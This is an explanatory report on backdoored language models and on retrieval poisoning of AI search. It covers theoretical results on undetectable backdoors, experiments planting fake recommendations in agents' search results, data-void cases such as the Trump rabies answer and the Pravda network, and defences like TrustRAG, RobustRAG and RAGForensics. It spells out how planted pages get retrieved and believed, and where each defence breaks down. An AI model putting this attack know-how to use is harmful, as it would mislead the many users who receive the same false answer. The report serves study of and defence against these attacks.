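For a model that should compute a nearly linear function, the defender picks two random points on a line through the suspicious input. Each point is chosen to look like an ordinary input, so an accurate model will probably be right about both. The defender extrapolates from the model's two answers to estimate the answer for the suspicious input, then repeats the process and takes the median estimate. Points close to the suspicious input would be less safe, because an attacker could have changed the model's answers throughout that area.

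Extending a line also magnifies errors. If the points lie 8 and 10 units from the suspicious input, and the model's answers there are 5 and 6, the line gives an estimate of 5 − 8 × ½ = 1. If each answer could be off by 0.1, the estimate could be off by 0.9. In the basic version of the method, the error grows roughly in proportion to the number of input dimensions.

The method works however the attacker built the backdoor, provided that the model is accurate on most inputs, which the defender can test, and that the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. The paper covers nearly linear and polynomial functions, as well as a class that includes shallow decision trees. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary and leave open whether common real-world data follows a suitable pattern.

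### Why the theorems do not settle data poisoning

An attacker who only contributes training data does not choose the model's random numbers or add a signature check, so the 2022 theorems do not apply to them. Such an attacker also cannot easily create the obfuscated circuits in Christiano and colleagues' impossibility proof.

The positive results do not apply either. Christiano and colleagues' defence requires a random trigger, but a poisoner chooses the trigger. Their bound would also be of little use for a large language model, because the model's VC dimension is so large. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues' method would need the correct answers to have a simple mathematical structure, and nobody has shown that answers to open-ended requests in ordinary language have one.

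Some theorems do address poisoned data. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to backdoor a linear model or ReLU network, even if the attacker does not know the rest of the data. But the paper does not consider whether a filter would catch that example, and it describes provably undetectable poisoning as an open problem.

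*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), an October preprint, comes closest to the case of instruction tuning. It considers dirty-label attacks whose trigger is a general rule, such as a writing style, so blocking known triggers one by one would not work. If an attacker can teach a model the rule with a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with as many examples from the same distribution can learn it by repeating the attacker's training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attack also fails because the model cannot learn it.

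Experiments on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters support this. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, attack success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the secret was designed to make the rule hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

However, the defender must already have inputs labelled as activating the backdoor. In the review example, someone who had found the poisoned reviews could learn what they had in common, but finding them is the difficult part. Kaneko states that the result covers only reconstructing the rule. It does not show that a defender can detect a backdoor, find a first trigger or remove the behaviour.

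### The case that the lag is overstated

Attackers who supply only data are weaker than many papers assume. They cannot set the learning rate, the order of the examples or the number of trainable weights, all of which affected the results of earlier experiments. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectability, because existing statistical defences can detect it.

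Many published attacks are fragile too. Moving a trigger phrase to another part of a review can make it much less effective, and Li and colleagues found in their survey that some older attacks failed on newer models. Researchers are also more likely to publish attacks that work, and they usually test them against defences that others designed for earlier attacks. Published attacks may therefore make attackers look stronger than they are.

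These points do not show that defenders are ahead. Researchers who propose defences also choose which attacks to test them against, and BEAT, which first reported perfect results, did worse in a later comparison. An attack's fragility also matters less if the attacker can practise on a similar open model and keep only the attack that works best. In 2024, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues reviewed the practical work on both sides and concluded that neither seemed to have "a clear upper hand".

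### What "lag" means

Defences lag behind attacks in the sense that a defence usually appears after the attack it is designed to stop, but this is common in computer security and is weak evidence of which side is ahead. Comparing the effort each side needs is also inconclusive, because planting a backdoor can take very few examples, but removing one can be quick if the defender has guessed the target behaviour.

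The evidence best supports the claim that defences lag in coverage and verification. Researchers can build backdoors that are triggered by a topic or input length, or whose responses vary in wording, more reliably than defenders can find them. A defender who finds no backdoor also cannot conclude that the model is clean. No theorem shows that defences against poisoned data must always lag.

Whether attackers are ahead in practice is unknown. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports no publicly documented case, up to 5 August 2026, in which someone planted a dormant behaviour in AI agents and later activated it to cause widespread destruction. This is a narrow scenario, and a less noticeable backdoor, such as one that slants product recommendations, could easily go unreported.

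## How do poisoned web sources cause systematic errors in AI search?

AI search products fetch web pages when a user asks a question and base their answers on them. Anyone who can put false text on those pages can change the answers without altering the model, which is called retrieval poisoning. One planted page can cause the same wrong answer for everyone who asks a certain question, sometimes in several products at once. Tests and a few real cases show that this works, mainly on topics that few reliable pages cover, but nobody has measured how often it misleads ordinary users.

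### From question to citation

AI search is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents fetched for each question. Suppose that a user asks for the best Mexican restaurants near Austin, Texas. A typical product goes through six steps:

1. A language model rewrites the question as one or more search queries.
2. A search engine retrieves pages that match these queries.
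3. The engine ranks the pages, and the product keeps those near the top.
4. The model reads the text of these pages, or only the snippet of about 25 words that comes with each search result.
5. The model writes an answer based on what it has read.
6. The product adds citations, which are links to the pages behind the answer.

Many RAG systems compare meanings as well as words when they retrieve texts. They convert the question Q and each text T into vectors and compute a similarity score,

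S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

where f_Q and f_T are the networks that produce the vectors. The system passes the k texts with the highest scores to the model. None of these steps checks whether a text is true.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, asked the Austin question of Co-STORM, an open-source agent that runs many searches and writes a report with citations. Its report initially recommended real restaurants such as Suerte and El Naranjo. They then intercepted one of its search results, a Reddit page, and added a 12-word recommendation for Sol Azteca, a restaurant they had invented. The new report called Sol Azteca "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit page. If an attacker had posted the recommendation on the page itself, a reader who followed the link would find it there, and the citation would seem to confirm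 it.

### Getting retrieved and being believed

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes two conditions that a planted text must meet to change an answer. The retrieval condition is that the system ranks the text among the few it passes to the model. The generation condition is that the text then leads the model to the false answer.

Their experiments show why a text needs to meet both conditions. They chose 100 factual questions from a public dataset and picked a wrong answer to each. They then added five planted texts per question to a collection of about 2.7 million Wikipedia texts. The system retrieved five texts for each question. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of questions to which the model gave the chosen wrong answer.

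| Planted texts | Planted share of retrieved texts | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Match the question but support no answer | 100% | 3% |
| Support the wrong answer but are not matched to the question | 48% | 69% |
| Do both | 96% | 97% |

A false text about the right subject may meet the retrieval condition without special effort. On a second dataset, HotpotQA, the system retrieved 99% of the texts that only supported the wrong answer, and their attack success rate was 100%. Unlike prompt injection, this attack gave the model no instructions. The texts made a false claim, and the model used it as it would any other source.

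The 97% figure comes from conditions that favoured the attacker. The attacker planted five texts per question and the system retrieved only five, so usually every retrieved text was planted. When the system retrieved 50 texts per question on HotpotQA, the ASR fell from 99% to 41%. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only if the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer. The 41% ASR is compatible with that claim, because many of the other 45 texts may not have contained the correct answer.

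AI search products rewrite the user's question, so a planted page has to match queries that the attacker cannot foresee. Zou and colleagues tested this indirectly by having GPT-4 reword the questions after they had written the planted texts. The attack success rate on the first dataset fell only from 97% to 87%. It fell further, to between 52% and 72% on three datasets, when an AI agent chose its own searches over several steps. These results date from 2024 and used models that are now old. The collections were also fixed, whereas a web search engine ranks pages by many other signals.

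### How this differs from a backdoor

Unlike a backdoor, retrieval poisoning leaves the model's weights unchanged, so further training on clean data would not remove the planted page. Replacing the model may not help either. In Zou and colleagues' tests on one dataset, the same kind of planted texts succeeded 88% to 97% of the time on eight language models.

The user's query acts as the trigger. The attacker does not have to teach the model to recognise it, because the retrieval system already matches queries with pages. People make the query for their own reasons, so the attacker does not have to get a strange phrase into their prompts either. On other questions the system behaves normally, much as a backdoored model does without its trigger. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 unrelated questions, the system retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

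The practical differences mostly favour the defender. A citation can lead an investigator to the false page, whereas a backdoored answer doesn't reveal which poisoned examples caused it. Deleting the page can end the effect, although copies may survive elsewhere and a search engine takes time to update its index. But someone has to notice the page first. Zhang and colleagues mention an editor of Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of fake articles on Russian history, which other editors did not discover for more than a decade.

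The two kinds of attack can also overlap. If a company trains a model on web text after an attacker has published the page, the false claim may enter the model's weights. Deleting the page would then not remove the claim from the model.

### 10,000 users and one question

Suppose 10,000 people ask an AI search product the same question, and it makes a random mistake in 5% of its answers. About 500 people get a wrong answer, but the mistakes differ. One answer may name a restaurant that has closed, and another may put a real restaurant in the wrong town. If everyone asked twice, only about 25 people (0.25%) would get two wrong answers, and few of them would get the same wrong answer both times.

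Now suppose that the search returns a planted page to all 10,000 people and that the page changes half of the answers. About 5,000 people get the same wrong answer. If each of them asks again, about 2,500 will get it a second time. Checking with a second product doesn't help much if it reads the same page. If the page changes half of that product's answers too, about 2,500 people will get the false claim from both products and would reasonably take the agreement as confirmation.

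In general, the probability that an answer mentions the planted claim M is

P(M) = P(E) × P(M | E)

where E means that the search returned the planted page. Repeating the question averages out random mistakes, but leaves this probability as it is. Statisticians call such an error systematic, like that of a scale that always shows two kilos too many.

Whether this applies to real products depends on how often they retrieve the same pages for different questions. Zhang and colleagues tested three open-source research agents, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions about 11 topics, such as cancelling a broadband contract or choosing antivirus software. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a page with user-written content that appeared in the search results for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved one product-comparison video for 11 different questions. Google's Gemini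 Deep Research, a commercial agent, cited one video about cancelling Xfinity broadband 19 times.

The overlap between different agents was smaller. Co-STORM and STORM shared 37 of the 181 recurring pages that either retrieved, about 20%. Both used Google's results, so products with different search engines may overlap less. A planted page will not necessarily affect every product, but an attacker can choose a page that several products use.

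### The Cornell experiments

Zhang and colleagues then measured how often a short addition to a user-written page changes the final report. Publishing spam to test this would have misled real people, so they altered the search results before they reached the agent. For each agent and topic, they chose the user-written page that the agent's searches had returned most often. They added about 13 words to that page's snippet, recommending a product, service or place they had invented. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini to write their reports.

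| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches returned the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report mentioned the invented name | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report mentioned it, when searches had returned the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The success rate over all runs was thus 22% to 37%. The 38% to 51% given in the paper's abstract covers only runs in which the agent received the altered page. At Co-STORM's rate, about 3,070 of 10,000 reports on similar questions would mention the invented name. Altering three pages per topic raised the overall rates to between 33% and 46%.

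Some agents read whole pages instead of snippets, which dilutes the planted text. The researchers tested this by adding about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, again with three pages per topic. The added text made up 4% or less of everything the agents retrieved, yet 18% to 31% of the reports mentioned the invented name. Once an agent had accepted a page, nothing on the page distinguished the added comment from the original ones.

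The two conditions failed separately on different topics. For weight-loss supplements, no agent ever retrieved the altered page, possibly because health authorities dominate the results. For cryptocurrency investments, the searches returned the page, but at most 30% of the resulting reports mentioned the invented investment. An invented roadside assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of reports. The researchers suspect that the model was less likely to accept claims about an unknown cryptocurrency. Each rate is based on only a few questions.

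The test makes it hard to say what a real attacker would achieve. The researchers chose the pages by looking at each agent's own searches, which an outsider could only approximate. They also put the added words directly into the snippet, whereas a real search engine selects the snippet and might leave them out. Moderators could delete the comment before the engine indexes it. On the other hand, the researchers put the added words at the end, where they were least likely to have an effect, and an attacker might get them nearer the top.

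The researchers also did not attack any commercial product. They only counted commercial agents' citations, although 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* links the finding to tools such as ChatGPT and Google's AI search. User-written sites supplied 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research, compared with 17% to 19% in the three open agents. OpenAI's agent may therefore be much less exposed to this attack, but these counts leave out pages that an agent read without citing, which could also have influenced its answers.

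After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements reported that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers there. In response, the researchers ran a further test on 460 questions about supplements with little evidence behind them. Co-STORM received the planted text in 21.5% of the runs and mentioned a nonexistent supplement in 10%. This rate is lower than in the main test, probably because the questions were more varied, but someone might buy or take a product because of such a recommendation.

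Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* also found that planted content succeeded less often among many clean documents. It produced the attacker's answer for about 80% of queries in controlled tests, but for nearly one in four when the search covered more than 100,000 clean documents. Other pages evidently offer some protection by competing with the planted content, so an attacker would do best where no other pages compete.

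### Data voids

A data void is a query for which few reliable pages exist, so whoever publishes first supplies the answer. The term comes from research on ordinary search engines. A planted page in a data void meets the retrieval condition almost automatically, because the search engine has little else to return. It also meets the generation condition more easily, because no other source contradicts its claim.

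In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain reported in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that he had published an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that the article cited the results of a supposed contest in South Dakota and that the site gets little traffic. By the next day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating that he was a champion, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*.

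This shows that a single page can mislead products from two companies, at least for a while. But Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone had searched for the subject, so Germain's page had no competition. The test gives no success rate, and a false claim about a well-covered subject would probably have failed. Data voids can also be more harmful than this one. eWeek adds that the BBC found similar tactics around medical supplements and retirement finance, where a new product name may have no independent coverage.

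A leading question can create a data void on even a heavily covered subject. On 25 June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist told a user that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. One screenshot of the answer shows that the user had asked when Trump died of rabies. Thousands of reliable pages reported on Trump that month, but their writers had no reason to deny that he had died of rabies, so the false story matched the question far better.

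AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* records that the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49, next to an unrelated ABC News report. The database also notes reports linking the case to r/poisonai, a Reddit group that publishes false stories to mislead AI systems. Its *DuckDuckGo* page includes the company's statement that the manipulation was deliberate. The group had 46,000 followers by August, when the advertising journalist Talisa Gray (2026) reported on it in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*.

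DuckDuckGo AI's false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies more likely came from retrieval than from poisoned training data. The answer cited a live web page and dated the death to 7 June, less than three weeks before the incident, which left very little time to train and release a model on the story. Accounts of the cause differ. An automatically generated summary in OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) attributes the error to poisoned training data, while Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* names Reddit as the source.

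Tom's Guide reports that the tool later stopped giving the false answer. That fits retrieval poisoning, which can end without any change to the model, but it does not show whether DuckDuckGo removed the page from its sources or blocked the answer. No source reports how many people saw the false answer, and many who asked the question may have been checking whether the trick worked.

### The Pravda dispute

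The largest suspected case involves the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder found that one site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

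The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suggested that the intended readers are machines. Its researchers argue this in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* and call the tactic "LLM grooming". The term covers two routes. False articles could enter a model's training data and change its weights, or a chatbot could retrieve them while answering. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, emphasised the second route in a passage quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), although Meduza's headline refers to the first.

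In March 2025, NewsGuard published an audit of ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. NewsGuard asked them about 15 false stories from the Pravda network and reported that they repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. Many news outlets covered the result, including Axios in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They asked four chatbots the same 13 questions from both Manchester and Bern. They repeated each question four times per chatbot and city to allow for random variation, which gave 416 answers. The table compares the two studies.

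| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4, all from brands that NewsGuard also tested |
| Subject of the questions | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 5 of NewsGuard's questions, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on details found only in Pravda stories |
| Full list of questions published | No | Yes |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% (21 of 416) |
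| Answers that cited a Pravda site | – | 8% (34 of 416) |

Part of the gap probably comes from how the two studies worded their prompts and scored the answers. Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, an opinion piece, objects that two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts tried to provoke falsehoods or presented them as facts. It also says NewsGuard counted answers as disinformation if they merely urged caution about an unverified claim. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain yes-or-no questions and counted only answers that confirmed the claim.

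The two results could be compatible. If NewsGuard's neutral prompts had produced false answers 5% of the time, the other two-thirds of its prompts would have had to produce them 47% of the time to reach 33% overall. Nobody outside NewsGuard can check this without the prompts and the individual results. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often ordinary users read Russian propaganda, since both studies used only prompts about false claims.

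The strongest evidence for data voids is which questions led chatbots to link to Pravda sites. Chatbots gave no such links in 96 answers to three questions on widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. They gave 20 links in 160 answers to five questions on obscure details, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. They gave 14 links in 160 answers to NewsGuard's five questions, though none for the question about whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social, according to the appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025). Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite these sites when they find nothing better, and that the problem is probably a lack of reliable pages rather than manipulation.

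The result counts against the stronger claim that propaganda has broadly changed the models' weights. If it had, false answers should also have been common on the general questions. But this evidence is limited because the 96 answers came from only three general questions, and repeating a question does not show how the chatbots would answer a different one.

The link to data voids counts much less against retrieval poisoning. A planted page is most likely to be retrieved when few other pages compete with it, so an attacker's successes should appear in data voids too. Lawfare describes how propagandists can exploit these voids by repeating a story on many fringe sites until AI systems pick it up. Alyukov and colleagues cannot rule out such exploitation, but they consider it unlikely because the network republishes propaganda on all subjects and does not seem to concentrate on neglected ones.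 However, a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids without targeting them.

The network's links also reach people and chatbots through Wikipedia and X. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found them among Wikipedia's sources and in Community Notes, the corrections users add to posts on X. A chatbot that avoided the Pravda sites could still read a Wikipedia article based on one of them.

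Only 4 of the 21 false answers in Alyukov and colleagues' study used a link to the Pravda network as support. Gemini produced 14 of the 21 and never cited a Pravda site. Its false answers may have come from other unreliable pages, from pages it read but did not cite, or from the model's own mistakes. Data voids filled by Pravda therefore explain the study's Pravda citations better than they explain its false answers.

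Counting only confirmed claims also misses some partial successes. Of the 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without endorsing the claim, about ten presented the claim as one side of conflicting reports. Such an answer might lead a reader to doubt something that reliable sources agree on. The choice of product mattered at least as much as the question. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations, citing a Pravda site in 27% of its answers, compared with 6% for Grok and none for ChatGPT.

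NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with ordinary search engines in August 2026, working with NewsGuard, and found that the chatbots failed less often. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false story or left a false premise unchallenged, while a search engine failed only if all the relevant links on its first page gave false information. These criteria favoured the search engines, so they probably do not explain the chatbots' advantage. The chatbots mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines linked to them, so their better result seems to come from how they used their sources, not from better retrieval.

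## What protects AI search against poisoned sources?

AI search can often withstand a planted page if enough legitimate pages answer the same question. Developers can filter the search results, have the model read each page separately, or trace a wrong answer back to the page that caused it. These methods work well in simulated attacks, but they tend to fail when most of the relevant pages come from one party with a stake in the answer. Google has banned attempts to manipulate its AI answers, though the same tricks reportedly still work.

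### Filtering the search results

Search companies have spent more than two decades improving how their engines rank credible sites above spam, and an attacker with a new website has to overcome that ranking. An attacker can avoid this by adding a comment to a page that already ranks well, as the Cornell researchers simulated with Reddit. The search engine cannot drop the page without losing the honest comments too.

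Filters that look for odd wording, like those used against backdoor triggers, do little to help because language models write planted texts fluently. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a filter that flagged texts less predictable than 90% of the collection missed every planted text on one dataset.

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for retrieved texts that are suspiciously alike, because an attacker who uses a language model to write several texts for one question usually gets similar results. It converts the retrieved texts into vectors, uses k-means clustering to split them into two groups by similarity, and discards a group if its vectors are unusually close together. To avoid discarding honest texts grouped with a single planted one, it also checks how much wording the texts share, since planted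 texts overlap more with each other than with honest ones.

In a second stage, the model writes down what it already knows about the question and compares this with the remaining texts. It discards conflicting or irrelevant texts, then answers from its own knowledge or from the texts, whichever seems more reliable. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of factual questions. The poisoning rates appear to correspond to one to five planted texts per question.

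| Poisoning rate | No defence | Clustering only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (one planted text) | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 6% | 2% |

A single planted text has nothing to cluster with, so most of the protection in the first row came from the second stage. Zhou and colleagues also tried planted texts that varied in content and style, and the ASR on another model stayed between 1% and 9%. But they used both stages, so this result does not show that clustering still detected the texts. Clustering could also remove legitimate pages, for example when many newspapers print the same agency report.

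TrustRAG did not reduce accuracy on clean data in this test, and answers took about twice as long. However, Llama could already answer 70% of the questions without searching, so it often had the information to reject a false text. People also use search for questions a model cannot answer from memory. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B correctly answered 2% of the current-events questions in RealtimeQA from memory and 61% with search results.

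### One answer per passage

RobustRAG, a defence by Xiang and colleagues, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. A planted passage can therefore corrupt only the answer drawn from it, whereas in ordinary AI search it can influence how the model reads the other passages.

Suppose a search for the world's highest mountain returns ten passages, two of which are planted and say "Mount Fuji". If the other eight say "Everest", then "Everest" wins the vote eight to two. If six passages are planted, "Mount Fuji" wins six to four.

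For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG uses a simple vote like this one. Let v₁ and v₂ be the votes for the most popular and second most popular answers among the honest passages that remain. An attacker who plants k′ passages cannot change the result if

v₁ − v₂ > k′

In the example with two planted passages, the honest passages vote eight to zero. The result is safe because that margin of eight is greater than the number of planted passages. If the honest passages had split five to three, the margin would be only two, and there would be no guarantee because the attacker could force a tie by using both planted passages to vote for the second answer.

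Answers in free text are harder to count because "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Everest" mean the same thing. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps those whose count reaches

μ = min(αn, β)

where n is the number of passages that produced an answer other than "I don't know". The model then writes the final answer from the surviving keywords alone. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. With ten answers the threshold is 2, so one planted passage cannot get "Fuji" onto the list, but two can. The model would then have to choose between "Everest" and "Fuji" without seeing that one had eight votes and the other two. A higher threshold would keep "Fuji" out but would also discard more honest keywords.

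The table shows results for Llama-2-7B with ten passages from Google Search. The last column gives the share of questions that RobustRAG is guaranteed to answer correctly whatever an attacker writes in one planted passage, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The biographies have quality scores out of 100 instead of percentages.

| Task | No defence, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed |
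|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, current events | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers, current events | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers, general facts | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

The guarantee describes the worst case, and RobustRAG did better against the attacks that Xiang and colleagues tried. On short answers about current events, attacks that planted false statements succeeded 76% of the time without a defence and 11% of the time with RobustRAG. The guarantee weakens as the number of planted passages grows, and it disappears when they make up half of the ten passages.

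RobustRAG slightly reduces the quality of short factual answers but has a larger effect on longer ones, because a list of keywords omits much of the passages' content. A second version keeps more detail by adding up the next-word probabilities that the model calculates from each passage separately. It scored 70.6 on the biographies, although its guaranteed score was only 38.8.

Questions that require facts from several passages are a bigger problem, since the model never reads two passages together. When Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4o on such questions without an attack, its accuracy was 82% with ordinary retrieval and 54% with RobustRAG. RobustRAG took 11 to 12 times as long as ordinary retrieval in their tests, while Xiang and colleagues measured 1.2 to 3.7 times. Running the separate requests one after another instead of in parallel might explain the difference.

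### Using rank and contradictions

RobustRAG gives the first and tenth search results equal votes. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) also take search rank into account, reasoning that an attacker will find it harder to reach the top. Three of them had worked on RobustRAG.

This method again has the model answer from each document separately. A second model then checks each pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other and, if two sets are equally large, chooses the one with higher-ranked documents. For instance, if the answer from the first two of four pages is "Everest" and the answer from the last two is "Fuji", it keeps the first two. The first model then reads the full text of the chosen documents together, so less information is lost than with keywords.

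The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, one of which contained planted instructions. Shen, Imana and colleagues report similar trends for planted false statements.

| Task | Defence | No attack | First document attacked | Tenth document attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts (accuracy) | None | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| | RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
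| Biographies (score out of 100) | None | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| | RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG had almost no cost without an attack, and the improvement over RobustRAG was largest for biographies.

Comparing every possible set of documents takes too long when there are many, so for 50 documents the system draws 20 random samples of two and compares those. Higher-ranked documents are more likely to be drawn. With the weights used in the tests, the first document appears in about four of the 20 samples, while the 50th is drawn at all for only about one question in 43. An attack on the 50th document had no measurable effect on GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on general facts, mainly because the system hardly ever read that document. An attack on the first document lowered accuracy from 68.6% to 60.8%.

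Shen, Imana and colleagues also prove that the chance of choosing a planted document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. The proof assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and that the contradiction detector rarely makes mistakes. With eight honest documents, for example, the detector must wrongly report a contradiction in fewer than about 6% of honest pairs. The detector they used gets about 9% of a standard test wrong and 30% of a deliberately difficult one. Those figures include other kinds of mistake, so they do not show whether the detector meets this limit.

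A planted claim may also not contradict any other source. Shen, Imana and colleagues argue that an attacker promoting a product must make the answer differ from the honest ones, which makes the attack detectable. That is convincing for a question with one right answer. But a page recommending the Cornell researchers' invented restaurant is compatible with pages recommending real ones, so the detector might not flag it.

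### When most of the pages come from one party

All these defences need enough honest pages that answer the question. Suppose someone asks whether a new supplement improves sleep, and the search returns ten pages. Seven do not answer the question, one independent review says no, and two pages planted by the seller say yes. The seller's answer wins the vote two to one, although only two of the ten pages are the seller's.

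RobustRAG's keyword threshold does not prevent this. Only three passages produce an answer, so the threshold falls from 2 to 0.6, which lets through a keyword found on a single page. ReliabilityRAG would select the seller's two pages because they form the largest consistent set, even if the review ranked first. TrustRAG could use the model's own knowledge, but its training data may contain nothing about a new product.

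Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that even a person could not work out the right answer from the passages alone unless useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on general facts, the success rate of attacks on RobustRAG rose from 27% at the lowest poisoning rate to 83% at the highest.

A search system could count publishers instead of pages, so that a seller with many pages would count only once. But it would first have to identify which sites share a publisher, which could be hard with a network as large as Pravda. When few independent pages exist, it may be safer for the system to say so than to choose an answer.

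The four papers on these defences and on tracing date from 2024 and 2025, and all simulate the attacks. Xiang and colleagues used current Google results, which are closer to real search than a fixed collection of texts, but they added the planted passages themselves. Their experiments therefore show what happens once a planted page has been retrieved, but not how often an attacker could get several pages into the search results.

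### Tracing an error to its source

If a false answer gets through, the operator can try to find the page responsible. Zhang, Liu and colleagues' system, RAGForensics, starts when a user reports a question and the wrong answer to it:

1. The system retrieves the texts most relevant to the question.
2. A language model judges whether each text tries to induce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
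3. The system removes the texts that do and retrieves replacements.
4. It repeats this until it has a full set of texts that the model considers harmless, then asks the original question again.

If the wrong answer remains, planted text probably did not cause it. The model may have learned the error in training, for example.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested the system on three kinds of attack and three datasets, with 50 reported errors for each combination. It classified 97.4% to 99.6% of the texts correctly, missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. They also tested two adaptive attacks, in which the planted texts included either the correct answer or a claim to support it, and the system missed at most 4.7% of them.

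The system starts with a known false claim to look for, so a filter that runs before any error should not be expected to do as well. The system also depends on the report being right. If someone reported a true answer as false, it could remove the legitimate pages that support that answer, because it is designed not to consider whether the answer is correct. An operator would need to check reports before acting on them, especially on disputed subjects.

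RAGForensics was also built for an operator who controls the whole collection of texts, whereas a search company can remove a page from its own index but not from the web. Zhang, Liu and colleagues add that the system cannot trace attacks meant to cause random errors, because the wrong answers do not point to a particular claim.

After removing a page, the operator has to repeat the query more than once to check that the removal worked. Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice* notes that the same search could produce different summaries from different sources. If a false claim had appeared in a fifth of the answers, and the answers were independent, five in a row would be clean 33% of the time even if the removal had done nothing. It would take 14 clean answers to bring that chance below 5%. The operator should also try other wordings, because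 they may retrieve a copy of the page.

### What companies have changed

On 15 May 2026, Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to its definition of search spam. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. The definition had not mentioned AI before, according to Gizmodo, but Google called the update a clarification, and PPC Land (2026) reports that it applied existing rules and introduced no new ones.

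Google's existing rules prohibit republishing other sites' content without adding anything, and creating several sites to hide mass production, if the purpose is to manipulate rankings. These rules could apply to the Pravda network. Another rule covers outside content placed on a reputable site mainly to benefit from its ranking, but it exempts forums and comment sections, where the Cornell researchers simulated their attack. Google could still act under its general ban on manipulating AI answers if it recognised the comment as manipulation. In *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, Southern (2026) cites the Cornell study as a reason why enforcement at the source is difficult.

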